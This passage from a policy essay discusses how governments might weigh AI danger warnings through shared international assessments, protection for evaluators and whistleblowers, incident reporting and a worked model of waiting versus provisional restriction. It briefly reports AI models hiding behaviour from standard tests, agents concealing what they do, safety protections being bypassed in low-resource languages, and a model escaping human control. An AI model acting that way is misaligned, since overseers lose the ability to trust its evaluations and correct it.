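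A model that hides its behaviour from a standard test could create such a blind spot. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that AI agents are becoming better at finding loopholes and concealing what they do. The institutes could reduce the risk by agreeing on how to report results while deliberately using different tests.

Two international reviews already give governments a shared account of the science. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) brought together over 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel. The other review comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans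 its first full report for 2027.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, also co-chairs the UN panel, and both bodies review much of the same research, so a government should count their agreement as less than two independent opinions. However, the panel has a mandate to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026). This should make a shared error easier to notice.

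The United States did not back the 2026 safety report, and Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that it voted against the UN panel, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that governments want assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from it, and that such bodies lose authority when one need outweighs the other. Without American support, the panel may find it harder to examine American laboratories.

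The panel also works more slowly than a cascade can spread. Its brief on the Hugging Face hack came out about two months after the incident, which was fast for a new international body. By contrast, suspensions of the AstraZeneca vaccine reached 17 EU countries in nine days. When it released the preliminary report, the UN (2026) warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence about AI is clear.

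A shared assessor can end herding if governments agree beforehand to act on its verdict, as many did with the European Medicines Agency. But if every government relies on the same assessor, they will all repeat its errors, and no country will have a different policy to compare with the common one. The countries that kept using AstraZeneca's vaccine gave the others such a comparison. The international institution that leaders proposed in September 2026 would need a way to preserve dissent, such as funding a second team that works from the same raw data without seeing the first team's conclusions.

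National AI capacity would help governments form independent judgements, even in countries that cannot test frontier models. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a brief from the UN panel, which says that test sets developed with native speakers let countries check how AI performs in their own languages. The panel's brief also says that people can more easily bypass safety protections in some languages with little training data. Such tests would give a country evidence that others lack about safeguards and usefulness, but not about acceleration.

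### Protecting whoever reports first

Every remedy so far depends on someone disclosing the evidence. A country might prefer not to, because it could face consequences like the travel bans that followed South Africa's report of Omicron. Developers and their employees have similar reasons to stay silent.

On 18 September 2026, over 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ. They also want evaluators to have protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Arvind Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, both signed despite disagreeing about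 how dangerous AI is, which suggests that independent evaluation appeals to people who expect it to find very different things.

The letter would let companies redact findings temporarily to protect intellectual property and security, so Anthropic might still have withheld much of the evidence METR found most informative in October, but not indefinitely.

IFP wants Congress to legislate on whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI argued that voluntary reporting has proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting, according to the institute. A duty to report puts honest companies at less of a disadvantage because their rivals must report as well. It works best for events that are easy to define, such as a break-in. Gradual acceleration has no obvious moment at which the duty would begin, so regular figures on research automation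 would be more useful for tracking it.

Aviation offers a model for protecting people who report problems. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI would need such exceptions, or a careless developer could escape responsibility by reporting quickly.

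An equivalent for countries would be an agreement to help any country that reports a danger before imposing restrictions on it. In the formal model of outbreak reporting, a country gains from reporting when it expects the help to outweigh the restrictions. For AI, help might mean access to technical experts or computing power for safety tests. However, governments could hardly promise never to restrict a dangerous model, and the reporting country would know this.

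### When a second assessment is worth the wait

An independent assessment takes time, and in an emergency a government may do best to follow a well-informed government immediately. Whether a second assessment is worth waiting for depends on how reliable it would be and how much harm would become unavoidable in the meantime.

Suppose a foreign government in the worked example has restricted AI after an alarm that raises the probability of danger from 10% to 18%. In this example, ignoring a real danger is nine times as harmful as acting needlessly. A second, independent assessment would be right 80% of the time.

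If another government follows at once and keeps the restriction, its expected loss is 0.82*c*, where *c* is the cost of a needless restriction. If it waits, the second assessment may wrongly reassure it (0.18 × 0.2 × 9*c* = 0.33*c*) or wrongly alarm it (0.82 × 0.2 × *c* = 0.16*c*). If the danger is real and the assessment detects it, the government still loses the share *w* of the harm that became unavoidable while it waited. Altogether,

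expected loss from waiting = 0.49*c* + 1.31*wc*.

Waiting is better than following if *w* is less than a quarter.

The government can also restrict AI provisionally and lift the restriction if the second assessment is reassuring. If a share *k* of the cost of a needless restriction falls before that review,

expected loss from a provisional restriction ≈ 0.49*c* + 0.65*kc*.

A provisional measure with a firm review date is better than waiting if *k* is less than twice *w*, and better than a permanent restriction if *k* is less than a half. It is therefore often the best choice, provided the government really would lift it.

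There is no case for waiting if the first mover is much better informed. If its assessments are right 90% of the time, its alarm raises the probability to 50%. A reassuring second assessment would lower that only to 20%, which is still above the 10% threshold, so the decision would not change. With these stakes, a second assessment is useful only if it is more reliable than the first. But the follower must be sure that the first mover acted on evidence, and the American order against Anthropic in June did not make that clear.

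In March 2020, a week was probably too long to wait. The British inquiry estimated that a week's delay accounted for 48% of deaths in England's first wave, about twice the maximum share at which waiting would be justified in the example. For AI, suppose that the harm that can still be avoided shrinks evenly until the danger arrives. METR's examination of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which is about a tenth of the two years in Anthropic's June warning, a fifth of one year and two fifths of six months. A second assessment of that length would be worth waiting for if the danger were one or two years away, but not if it were six months away. The assumption of even shrinkage is crude. If the danger is a single event, such as a model escaping human control, waiting does no harm until the event occurs and may be disastrous afterwards.

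Governments can shorten the wait by preparing before they know whether they will need to act. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while rapidly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. They argue that governments cannot wait until AI has transformed society, because this capacity takes years to build. Their proposals, as listed in Clark's *Import AI 456*, include reporting requirements with outside audits, information-sharing between governments and rules that take effect only under stated conditions.

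A government with trained testers and a right to inspect laboratories would have its own evidence and less need to copy a foreign ban. This preparation would still be useful if the warning proved false, because the same staff could investigate other risks. The argument depends on a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, which Winter and Bullock assume but do not try to prove.

Preparation also has political risks. To keep rules flexible, governments might let agencies skip public consultation, which would weaken democratic oversight. Winter and Bullock oppose a large expansion of emergency powers and say the powers they propose are not easily abused. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who supports their recommendations, is less sure, and suggests that a determined government can turn a modest power into a much more forceful one. The use of export law against Anthropic's models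 in June makes his concern reasonable.
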